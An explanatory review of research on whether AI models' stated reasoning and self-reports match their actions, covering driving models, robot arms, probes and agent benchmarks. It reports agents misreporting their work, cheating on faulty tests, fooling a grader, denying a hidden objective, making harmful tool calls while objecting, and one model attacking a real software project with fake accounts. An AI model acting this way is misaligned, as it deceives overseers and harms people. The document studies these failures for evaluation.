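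The "do" means that the tester sets the decision instead of waiting for the model to write it. Waiting would not be enough, because the model mostly writes "turn right" where the road or the route goes right anyway. If the tester changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to plan a right turn even though the camera images still favour staying in the lane. If the tester overwrites an earlier step, the model has to rewrite the later steps based on the new one, and the trajectory has to follow from them.

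This requirement is very strict because the scene does not appear on the right-hand side. A model that met it would plan its turn from the words "turn right" alone, without using the position of the kerb. A useful driving model is unlikely to do that, so in practice testers require only that, when the scene is held fixed, a new decision changes the trajectory in the direction it implies.

Foutter and colleagues also define a check that needs only recorded outputs. A judge checks five pairs for consistency: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the decision and the trajectory, and the justification and the trajectory. They prove that if a policy meets the causal definition and the judge makes no errors, all five pairs are always consistent. One clear contradiction therefore shows that a policy does not meet the definition.

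An agent's explanations and actions can agree even when neither depends on the other. A robot that worked out both separately from the same camera images could pass every consistency check, but editing its explanations would not change its actions.

The proof also assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one before. A robot that always turned right after writing "turn left" would satisfy the equation, because its text completely controls its turns, but it would fail the consistency check. A tester therefore needs to record how the action changed as well as whether it changed.

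### Editing the reasoning of four driving models

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo, whose text reaches the planner in different ways. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset. For each scene, they recorded the model's own reasoning and trajectory. They then replaced the reasoning with an edited version and had the model plan again with the same images, motion history and random seed.

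| Edit | What replaces the original reasoning | What a response would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The model needs some text |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length | The model needs real words |
| Reversal | A language model's rewrite, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left" | The decision matters |
| Negation | A fixed template, such as "the path is clear" for "stop for the pedestrian" | The decision matters |
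| Swap | A decision sentence from another scene | The decision matters, even in wording the model produced itself |

The test measured the average distance between matching points on the new and original trajectories. A large distance means the edit changed the plan, but it doesn't show whether the car drove well or badly.

A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. So Manalu and colleagues also inserted a paraphrase of each original and subtracted its effect:

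effect of the edit = distance after the edit − distance after the paraphrase

If a reversal moves the trajectory by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the calculated effect of meaning is 0.6 m. The subtraction can understate the influence of meaning because it ignores direction. Suppose a paraphrase shifts the car 0.3 m forward, and a reversal shifts it 0.3 m forward and 0.4 m to the left. The two distances are 0.3 m and 0.5 m, so the calculated effect is 0.2 m, although the change of meaning moved the car 0.4 m.

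To compare models, each effect was divided by the distance the trajectory moved when the cameras were blanked. In Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the decision had an effect of 0.639 m and blanking the cameras moved the trajectory by 3.28 m, so the scaled effect is 0.639 / 3.28, or about 19.5%. The table gives all effects on this scale.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Reversal | Negation | Swap |
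|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% |

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The scale makes this hard to judge, because blanking the cameras is a far bigger disturbance than any ordinary change of decision. A car that nudges right instead of left may need to move only half a metre, so 19.5% could be most of the correct response. The scale also depends on how much a model uses its cameras. A model that plans mainly from the car's recent motion, as Song and colleagues found in the models they trained, would barely react to blank cameras, so even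 a small effect of text would look large. The distances also have no direction, so a car that moved the wrong way would score the same as one that followed the new text.

### Responding to text or to its meaning

The pattern across each row is more informative than any single figure. On both datasets, removing AutoVLA's text had more effect than changing its meaning. The same was mostly true of ORION, and reversing its reasoning had no more effect than paraphrasing it. However, the edits to ORION's text changed the justification that follows the recommended action, so the original recommendation may still have guided the planner.

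Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text changes almost nothing, but all three changes of meaning have substantial effects. A tester who only deleted the text would have concluded that it was irrelevant. The model can evidently plan much the same trajectory without the text, but a wrong sentence can still make it plan the wrong one. Alpamayo-R1, which has the same architecture but no reinforcement learning after its initial training, responds strongly only to reversals.

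In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in a driving simulator and recorded the direction of each change. On an empty road, they gave Alpamayo-1.5 a sentence about stopping for a stationary car. This shortened the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.39 m on average, while a sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. When they repeated the stopping sentence at every step of a drive, the car was 20.1 m behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. The same sentence had a much weaker effect on Alpamayo-R1, changing its planned distance over two seconds by 0.07 m.

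ORION's reactions to its text had little to do with the text's meaning. Sentences about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made it drive faster, at over 8 m/s instead of 6.45 m/s. Nguyen and colleagues also took a passage that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it at every step. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.43 m, although the passage recommended maintaining speed. Shuffling the words shortened the distance by nearly as much (0.42 m), and filling the same space with repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by about twice as much (0.82 m).

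Yet ORION looked like the more faithful model when Nguyen and colleagues compared text with behaviour directly. Its stated and actual speed changes agreed at least 74% of the time in every scenario and at every distance. For Alpamayo-1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the model's own car was already moving very slowly while its text still called for slowing down. ORION's text and trajectory agreed because both responded to the same scene, so their agreement did not show that the model was faithful.

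ORION was trained in the simulator, but the Alpamayo models were trained on real driving. The unfamiliar simulated images probably made the Alpamayo models rely more on text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. This unfamiliarity less easily explains the contrast in the direction of the effects.

### Removing or adding an object

Editing the text tests whether the trajectory depends on the reason, but not whether the reason refers to anything that matters in the scene. To test that, a tester can remove the object the explanation names and run the model again.

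The tester first has to work out what should happen when the scene changes. *CausalDriveBench* sorts the objects in a scene into three kinds. An active object is one whose removal would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading, such as a green light that lets the car proceed. A dormant object makes no difference now but could within half a second, such as a pedestrian waiting beside a crosswalk. A distractor, such as a van parked well out of the way, makes no difference now and could not within that time. If a model's explanation mentions the waiting pedestrian as someone to watch, and its trajectory stays the same when the pedestrian is removed, the explanation may still be accurate. Removing a distractor is a useful control because any response probably comes from the image editing. However, these labels describe what matters to a sensible driver, and the policy under test may respond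 to something else.

Manalu and colleagues chose objects cited in each model's reasoning, since two models may cite different objects in the same scene. Software located the object in every camera view and people corrected the outlines. An image-editing model then erased the object, its shadow and its reflections, and the researchers discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote new reasoning and planned a new trajectory from the edited images.

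The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the removed object, but the trajectory did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, its reasoning was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues compared these outputs by eye and gave examples rather than a rate, so it is unclear how common such mismatches are.

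An unchanged trajectory has several possible explanations here. The truck may never have influenced the plan, or the car's recent motion, which the researchers left unchanged, may have been enough to produce it. A changed trajectory would be ambiguous too, because the truck could affect the text and the trajectory separately. To separate these routes, a tester can combine the two kinds of change:

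- remove the truck but put the original sentence back, which shows what the truck does without the text;
- keep the truck but insert the sentence the model writes when the truck is gone, which shows what the text does without the truck.

Foutter and colleagues instead used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes, and a judge model assessed the responses. Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its trajectory in 15.4%, but both were appropriate, with the action following from the stated hazard, in only 4.6%. If the reasoning and trajectory had been independent, both would have been appropriate in about 2.6% of cases. The difference between 4.6% and 2.6% is only one or two scenes. The models had not been trained on generated images, which may account for some of the low scores.

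### Checking left and right

Manalu and colleagues also ran a simpler test without editing. They took scenes where a model's reasoning committed it to going left or right and checked which side of its starting line the planned trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Stated and actual direction agree | Rate | Gap between median endpoints for "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
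| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models do no better than chance, even though their trajectories respond to changes in meaning. This may be partly because the endpoint is a poor measure of small movements, and the published examples of Alpamayo's left and right decisions are nudges around obstacles.

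Road curvature can easily hide a nudge. A car that travels a distance d along a gentle bend of radius r ends up roughly d²/2r to the side of its original line of travel. Over 50 m on a bend with a radius of 500 m, the offset is 50²/(2 × 500) = 2.5 m. If the road bends right and the car correctly nudges half a metre to the left within its lane, it still finishes about 2 m to the right, and the test records a contradiction. A car that steers around a truck and returns to the middle of the lane can also finish on either side of its original line.

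The tiny gap between the medians is inconclusive, because scatter in the endpoints could hide even perfectly executed nudges. If every nudge were half a metre in the stated direction, the "left" and "right" endpoints should differ by about 1 m on average. But if bends scatter the endpoints with a standard deviation of 5 m, the standard error of the gap between two groups of about 78 trajectories is also around 1 m.

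AutoVLA's high score has the opposite weakness. A gap of 7 m suggests that many of its statements were about turns at junctions, which are easy to tell apart. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which could produce both the word "left" and the left turn. The score shows good agreement, but the edits in the earlier table suggest that little of that agreement comes from the meaning of the text.

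A better test would measure the car's largest offset from the centre of its lane. Better still, a tester could compare "nudge left" with "nudge right" in the same scene and record the signed difference between the trajectories, which cancels out the effect of the bend. Manalu and colleagues' reversals already produce such pairs of trajectories, but their reported effects leave out the direction.

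Braking is easier to measure than nudging, because curvature hardly affects it. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found that correcting Alpamayo-1.5's text changes how it brakes. In one scene, the text mentioned a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. When the researchers replaced this text with a sentence about stopping for the arrow, the planned trajectory slowed towards a stop, and its error relative to the recorded drive fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

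They also built a system that corrects the text as the model writes it. A second model estimates whether the sentence will be correct and, if that looks doubtful, favours better next words. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, the total reduction in speed after such statements nearly tripled, and the share of drives with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The driving model did not change, so these improvements must have come through its text. Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning therefore seems to influence its speed, but whether it influences small sideways movements is still unclear.

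### Unnatural text and sufficient causes

One objection to editing the explanation is that the new text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's reaction reveals little about normal driving. Researchers can test part of this objection, whether the editing procedure itself changes the planned trajectory, by putting the model's own text back unchanged. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, Alpamayo's planned trajectory was identical and ORION's differed by less than 2 mm.

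That check shows that the procedure itself doesn't distort the result, but the new sentence may still be unlike what the model would normally write. Researchers can reduce this problem by using sentences the model produced itself, as in the swaps, or by choosing among words it was already likely to write, as Karnik and colleagues' system does. Unnatural wording can't fully explain ORION's result, because its own braking passage worked just as well with the words shuffled.

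Ignoring a false sentence may also be the correct behaviour. If a pedestrian is standing in front of the car and the edited text reads "the path is clear", the text should not affect how the car drives. Testers should therefore correct wrong sentences as well as corrupt right ones, since a model that uses its reasoning properly should respond to the corrections.

The second objection is that an action may have several causes, each enough on its own to produce it. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in a simulated road while repeatedly inserting text describing a clear road. With the inserted text, Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without it, the model had stopped every time. When a stopped car filled the lane, the text had no effect. A tester who used only the stopped car would have wrongly concluded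 that the model ignored its text.

DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, writes text before each group of ten movements. Karnik and colleagues replaced that text in 100 simulated tasks. The arm succeeded in 86% of them with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 87–91% with various claims reversed, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. When the text announced a grasp or a release, the gripper moved that way only 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise hardly moved. These gripper figures may slightly understate how well the text matches the movements, because the text can announce a grasp while the arm is still on its way to the object.

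In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect by making the instruction wrong. They used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the images alone can't show which task the robot should do.

| Instruction | Text before the movements | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with the objects renamed | 76.5% |
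| Names the wrong object | The model's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | What the model writes when given the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the instruction is equally wrong and only the text differs. Supplying the right text raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved. The text was also natural, because the model had written it from the current image. The procedure doubled the markers around the text, which may have changed the size of the effect, but the extra markers contain no information about which object to pick up.

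In Karnik and colleagues' tests the instruction was always correct, so the robot could succeed by following it, whatever the text contained. Trinh and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Renaming objects in the text lowered performance by 19.3 points in an earlier run of the ten tasks that share a scene, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in three other sets of tasks, where the robot needs language less because the scene or the form of the task helps determine what to do. This explanation may be incomplete, because renaming objects still lowered performance somewhat when the instruction was correct, whereas Karnik and colleagues detected no drop from changing objects' identities. The two studies used different tasks and edits.

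If the hospital robot writes its reasoning before it moves, the tester should edit that reasoning at forks where nothing else decides the turn. When similar items are waiting at equal distances on both sides, changing "the urgent item is on the left" to "the urgent item is on the right" has a fair chance of changing the turn. If a bright red tag is visible on the left, the camera image alone may be enough to send the robot left, so an edit that doesn't change the turn would show little about whether the robot ever uses its written reasoning.

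### Looking for the reason inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model without editing its text. As a neural network processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers passed from one layer to the next. A probe is a small classifier trained to use these numbers to predict something, such as the decision the model is about to make.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used probes on an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Its model, Qwen3-8B, can answer directly or write its reasoning first. The assistant has five possible reasons for speaking, including correcting a fact, defining a concept and supplying data.

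To see when the model reached its decision, Mendi and Bent measured how well a probe could tell "speak" from "stay silent", on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe scored 0.66, little better than the 0.63 a classifier scored using only the words of the conversation. The probe's score stayed at about that level through three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.98 at the end. In a version trained to answer directly, the probe scored 0.997 before any output. This suggests that the reasoning version decided while writing, although the early signal was somewhat stronger when they used full conversations instead of short extracts.

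The model's stated reason matched the one marked correct in the dataset in 37.8% of cases before further training. This rose to 42.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, and to 47.4% with an extra reward for decisions that depended on the reasoning.

The correct reason is a fact about the conversation, so a model can name it without having used it, and can also be honest about a bad reason. The rise from 0.378 to 0.474 is therefore not necessarily a gain in faithfulness. It is also uncertain, because Mendi and Bent's counts imply roughly 150 cases per version, which gives the increase a 95% interval of about −2 to 21 percentage points. GPT-5 sorted the stated reasons into the five types. When two people sorted 120 of them, they agreed poorly with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.21).

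Cases where the stated reason differed from the correct one are more informative, because a probe's prediction can match either one. Mendi and Bent trained probes on cases where the two reasons matched, then applied them to the 82 to 89 cases per version where the reasons differed.

| Version | Before writing: probe matches stated / correct reason | After writing: probe matches stated / correct reason |
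|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 25.8% / 34.8% | 40.4% / 20.2% |
| Rewarded for correct decisions | 51.2% / 20.2% | 51.2% / 14.3% |
| Also rewarded for depending on its reasoning | 29.3% / 36.6% | 39.0% / 19.5% |

In the first and third versions, the probe favoured the stated reason only after the model had written it. Mendi and Bent infer that the model constructed the reason while writing, rather than reporting one it already held. The second version fits this account less well, because the probe leaned towards the stated reason from the start, though not significantly in statistical terms.

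The high match after writing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the probe may only be detecting the text. Once the model has written "the group has the wrong deadline, so I should correct it", it processes those words, and its activations carry information about them. A probe for "correcting a fact" would detect that information even if the reason played no part in the decision. A tester could check for this by inserting a reason that the model did not write. If the probe reports the inserted reason just as readily, it is detecting the text.

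Probing before the model writes avoids this problem, but it can miss a reason that forms only during the writing. Such a reason can still shape a decision that forms later, so a low early score doesn't show that the explanation is false.

Even a probe that reads the right information at the right time shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. Mendi and Bent therefore went back to changing the text. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the untrained model's decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect came from disturbing the format, which pushed the model towards how it behaves without reasoning, when it speaks at almost every opportunity. The 27.7% figure therefore overstates how much the decisions depend on the second half of the reasoning. The difference of 12.6 percentage points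 is better evidence of dependence on the reasoning, because keeping the real first half preserved some decisions that filler did not.

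## Comparing a language-model agent's self-reports with its conduct

Most people who use a language-model agent can't edit its reasoning or read its activations, but they can ask it about its behaviour. The model that selects the actions then also explains them, in response to a different prompt. This removes one source of error, because nobody has to copy a goal into a separate goal model. But the explanation is still a separate output, and training may have shaped it differently from the agent's conduct.

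What a self-report can show depends on when the tester asks for it. An answer given before the task is a promise or a prediction, and one given during the task is a comment on an action under way. After the task, the model can draw on the record of what it did.

### Before the task

Companies often move an agent to a new language model but keep its role description, stored memories and rules. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent still behaves as before. They used three models and 96 workplace test items covering 12 regulated fields. In each run, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a scenario with several options, only some of which complied with policy, and challenged its choice. Three quarters of the items added a specific kind of pressure,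 such as urgency, a manager's demand or an argument that the rule didn't apply.

A judge model scored the agent's first answer from 1 (no commitment to the rules) to 5 (rules are non-negotiable under any pressure). It also checked whether the agent's choice after the challenge followed the rules.

| Model | Runs scoring 4 or 5 for commitment | Average score | Runs that broke policy after the challenge (95% interval) |
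|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 4.90 | 6.2% (3.9–8.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 4.94 | 5.5% (3.1–8.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 4.98 | 2.9% (1.1–5.0) |

Every run professed strong commitment, so the answer could not help anyone predict which runs would break policy. Bayes' rule shows this for GLM:

P(breaks policy | professes commitment) = P(professes commitment | breaks policy) × P(breaks policy) / P(professes commitment) = 1 × 0.062 / 1 = 0.062

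The probability of a violation is 6.2% both before and after the tester asks. A question is informative only if agents that will behave differently tend to give different answers. For example, if half of the GLM runs that later broke policy had hedged when asked, along with 5% of the others, a hedged answer would raise the probability of a violation to about 40%, and a firm answer would lower it to about 3%.

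The average scores rise in the same order as compliance, but three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Gemma's answers also did not reflect a large change in its conduct. Without its persona and memories, it broke policy in 8.8% of runs instead of 2.9%, yet its answers still expressed strong commitment every time.

Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question might work better, although they didn't try one. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) offers one way to write such questions. Before a task that requires a model to report its confidence, the model rates statements about two strategies: matching its confidence to its accuracy, and keeping its confidence stable. If a model agrees strongly with both, the tester learns that it tends to agree but learns little about what it will do.

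Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked models which tools a task required, without letting them carry it out, and separately recorded which tools they used when free to act. On 398 tasks that required no tools, such as translating or summarising, GPT-5 correctly said that it needed none in 94.2% of cases, but it used no tools in only 58.5%. In at least 35.7% of these tasks, therefore, it said it needed no tool but used one when free to act.

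One version of Qwen3-235B showed the opposite pattern. It named no tools in 8.0% of the tasks and used none in 45.5%, so in at least 37.4% it named tools but then used none. Its conduct was better than its self-report, which shows that mismatches don't always come from an agent overstating how well it behaves.

Researchers also give models general questionnaires about their character, often ones that psychologists wrote for people. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* compared models' answers with six traits derived from 27,803 records of agents at work. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even self-reported extraversion had a correlation of only 0.07 with the similar behavioural trait "energetic".

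A questionnaire written for people might cover the wrong things when given to a language model. To rule this out, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and a statistical analysis grouped most of the useful items into five traits. The models also produced 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts. Three judge models rated these responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

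| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, takes care) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

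Each figure is a correlation across the 25 models. For guardedness, it would be high if the models that described themselves as more cautious were also those that raters found more cautious. People and judge models largely agreed about which models were guarded, so the models really did differ, but their self-reports did not reflect the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The self-reports were also very stable from run to run, so repeating the questions would not have corrected the mismatch.

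The responsiveness row suggests a problem with using a judge model to check self-reports. The judges' ratings seemed to support the models' descriptions of themselves (0.53), but people's ratings of the same models hardly did (0.18). The judges and the models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about behaviour. This result is only suggestive, because the difference just reached statistical significance in a single test (p = 0.04), and with 25 models the 95% interval around 0.18 runs from −0.21 to 0.46.

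All these questions come before the model has seen the situation in which it will act. Okcu and colleagues examined the situation itself in their key-and-door grid world. They estimated from its activations where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The "belief-action gap" is the value lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs:

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

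Suppose the hospital robot's activations suggest an 80% chance that a sample is on the left and a 20% chance that it is on the right, and finding the sample is worth 1. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2. If the robot goes right, its gap is 0.6. If it goes left, the gap is zero even if the sample is on the right, because the robot acted on what it had reason to believe.

In the grid world, the average gap was 0.467 before the model wrote its reasoning and 0.268 afterwards. On steps where the researchers correctly read the model's position, key and door from its activations, the gap fell from 0.514 to 0.288, so misreading these facts does not explain the gap. The size of the fall is less certain because the values inferred for the period before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The first gap therefore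 partly measures how poorly the researchers could infer what the model valued.

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly about its surroundings. In three examples, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked, yet chose that direction and hit the wall. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

### During the task

An agent can also contradict itself within a single task by refusing a request in words while carrying it out with a tool. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 30 models in *Lumen-bench*. They wrote 108 requests that were clearly wrong but sounded like ordinary office work, such as filtering out female job applicants, and gave each model 21 general-purpose tools. They ran 194,400 trials, varying the language, the social pressure and whether the system prompt mentioned ethics.

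The models made a substantive tool call in 16,822 cases. A judge model labelled 86.19% of these as plain compliance and 8.57% as a "say-do gap", in which the model made a harmful call while refusing or objecting on ethical grounds. In one such case, Qwen3-14B tried to arrange a bribe while objecting that it was illegal. In another 4.07%, the model used a tool for another purpose, such as reporting the request to the compliance department. A tester who looked only at tool calls would have counted this last group as violations too.

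The 8.57% rate excludes the many trials in which the model made no substantive call. The say-do gap occurred in about 0.7% of all completed trials. The rate also varied widely between models.

| Model | Substantive tool calls | Share with a say-do gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 272 | 50.37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,603 | 37.55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 21.62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,246 | 8.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,036 | 4.08% |
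| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 1.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 0 | Undefined |

The first two models account for about half of all the say-do gaps, so 8.57% does not describe a typical model. GPT-5 mini had no gaps in three calls, but its true rate could still be as high as 56% (the top of the Wilson interval). The three models in the last row never made a substantive call in response to these requests. They might have refused or been unable to use the tools, so Bonás and colleagues also gave the models legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110, which shows that its refusals did not come from inability.

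The judge's errors make the overall rate uncertain. Adjusting for them with 83 cases that one researcher labelled by hand gives a rate of 12.89%, with an interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. The contradiction is still real in many cases, because 69.26% of the say-do gap calls changed records or files when the researchers replayed them in a simulated company.

The label does not show whether the objection came before or after the harmful call, because the judge read the final text together with all the tool calls, and a model could continue for several steps after its first call. If the model writes "I can't do this" and then makes the forbidden call, it has broken its refusal. If it writes the same sentence after the call, it may have changed its mind late or be giving a false account of what it did. Testers should record the order, because an objection made before the call leaves time to stop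 it.

A model sometimes takes an action that it objects to only when asked about it separately. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, although no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

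When asked directly, Mythos 5 evidently gave a correct judgement that did not govern its conduct. An operator who had asked it beforehand whether such an attack would hurt anyone would have received a reassuringly correct answer.

### After the task

Agents usually finish a task with a short report, and many users read nothing else. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined such reports from 44 model versions, on tasks where a faulty test conflicted with the instructions. A keyword search found that 72.8% of reports from honest runs mentioned the conflict, compared with 18.5% of those from runs where the agent cheated. Correcting for the search's errors raised these figures to about 83% and 51%.

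Unlike the promises in Kang and colleagues' study, these reports carry information about the agent's conduct. If agents cheat in 20% of runs, the corrected figures imply that they cheat in about 42% of the runs whose report omits the conflict and 13% of those whose report mentions it. An omission is therefore a good reason to inspect a run, but a report that mentions the conflict doesn't rule out cheating. A report can also mention a faulty test without admitting that the agent exploited it.

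Newer models disclosed the conflict more often. In honest runs, the keyword search found a mention of it in 54.6% of reports from versions released before July 2026 and 87.2% from later ones, including all 60 reports from Claude Opus 5. But a model may disclose less after retraining. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that as reinforcement learning continues, models with the same earlier training can come to differ in whether they disclose a failed attempt. A tester should therefore repeat the check for each new version, even if it performs its tasks as well as the old one.

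One reason for omissions may be that training rewards the report as part of the answer, so admitting a fault could lower the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the report separately. After the main answer, a system message prompts the model for a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut.

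In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length, which might fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. The model would therefore have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour if it had misbehaved in 20% of its answers, and about 7% if it had misbehaved in 60%.

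OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to ambiguous instructions or to the model not recognising its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't detected. In another experiment, OpenAI trained both the answer and the confession with a weak grader. The answers got worse as the model learned to fool the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI explains that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one.

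These results show that the confessions are useful, but not that the training made the model more honest. If the untrained model would have confessed anyway when asked, the training may only have made its confessions more thorough. A test of honesty would compare the two models in a situation where the untrained model gives false confessions. A further control would make the same request in an ordinary follow-up question, to see whether the special confession format contributes anything. A separate format may add little by itself. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) prompted a model, with no extra training, to fill in a structured self-report alongside its answer, and the self-report mirrored the answer.

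In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a model that lied. They gave GPT-4.1 a user's task and a hidden objective in its system prompt, and told it to keep the objective secret. For example, it had to book flights for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, even when other airlines were much cheaper. The ordinary model always denied having a hidden objective when asked afterwards.

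They then trained the model on 385 school-level questions. In the training examples, the model answered each question once correctly and once incorrectly, and each time truthfully said whether its answer was correct when asked. None of these examples involved a hidden objective, but after training, the model's answers identified almost perfectly which runs had one. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

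The training changed the model's self-reports but had no significant effect on how often it achieved its hidden objectives. The model's admissions were also about its instructions rather than its actions. It completed the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but admitted to having one whether or not it had succeeded, so a tester still needs the log to find out what an agent did.

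The objective was also written in the prompt, so the model could read it while answering. A goal learned during training would not be there for the model to repeat. The training included both deliberate wrong answers and honest admissions, so a control model trained only on the admissions would help show which part mattered. A model that already admits factual errors when asked has little to learn from practising such admissions.

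### Why self-reports and conduct differ

A model may lack information about its own behaviour. This fits OpenAI's account of the missed confessions, and perhaps Contreras's result for guardedness, since nothing in a conversation shows a model how cautious it is compared with 24 others. But models can report some of what they have learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tracked a model as it learned to switch to French in response to a trigger. The rate at which the model reported this behaviour stayed near zero until it had learned it, then rose above 50%. Ignorance also can't explain why GPT-4.1 denied an objective that was written in its prompt, or why a model would object to a bribe while arranging it.

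Developers also train models to appear helpful and careful, which could change how models describe themselves without changing how they behave. Contreras suggests this explanation, and it fits the universal promises to follow policy. Self-reports came closest to people's ratings on verbosity, a trait for which neither answer sounds especially virtuous. Li and colleagues found that questions about harm exposed hidden objectives less well than questions about secrecy, partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful. The researchers also suspect that training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful.

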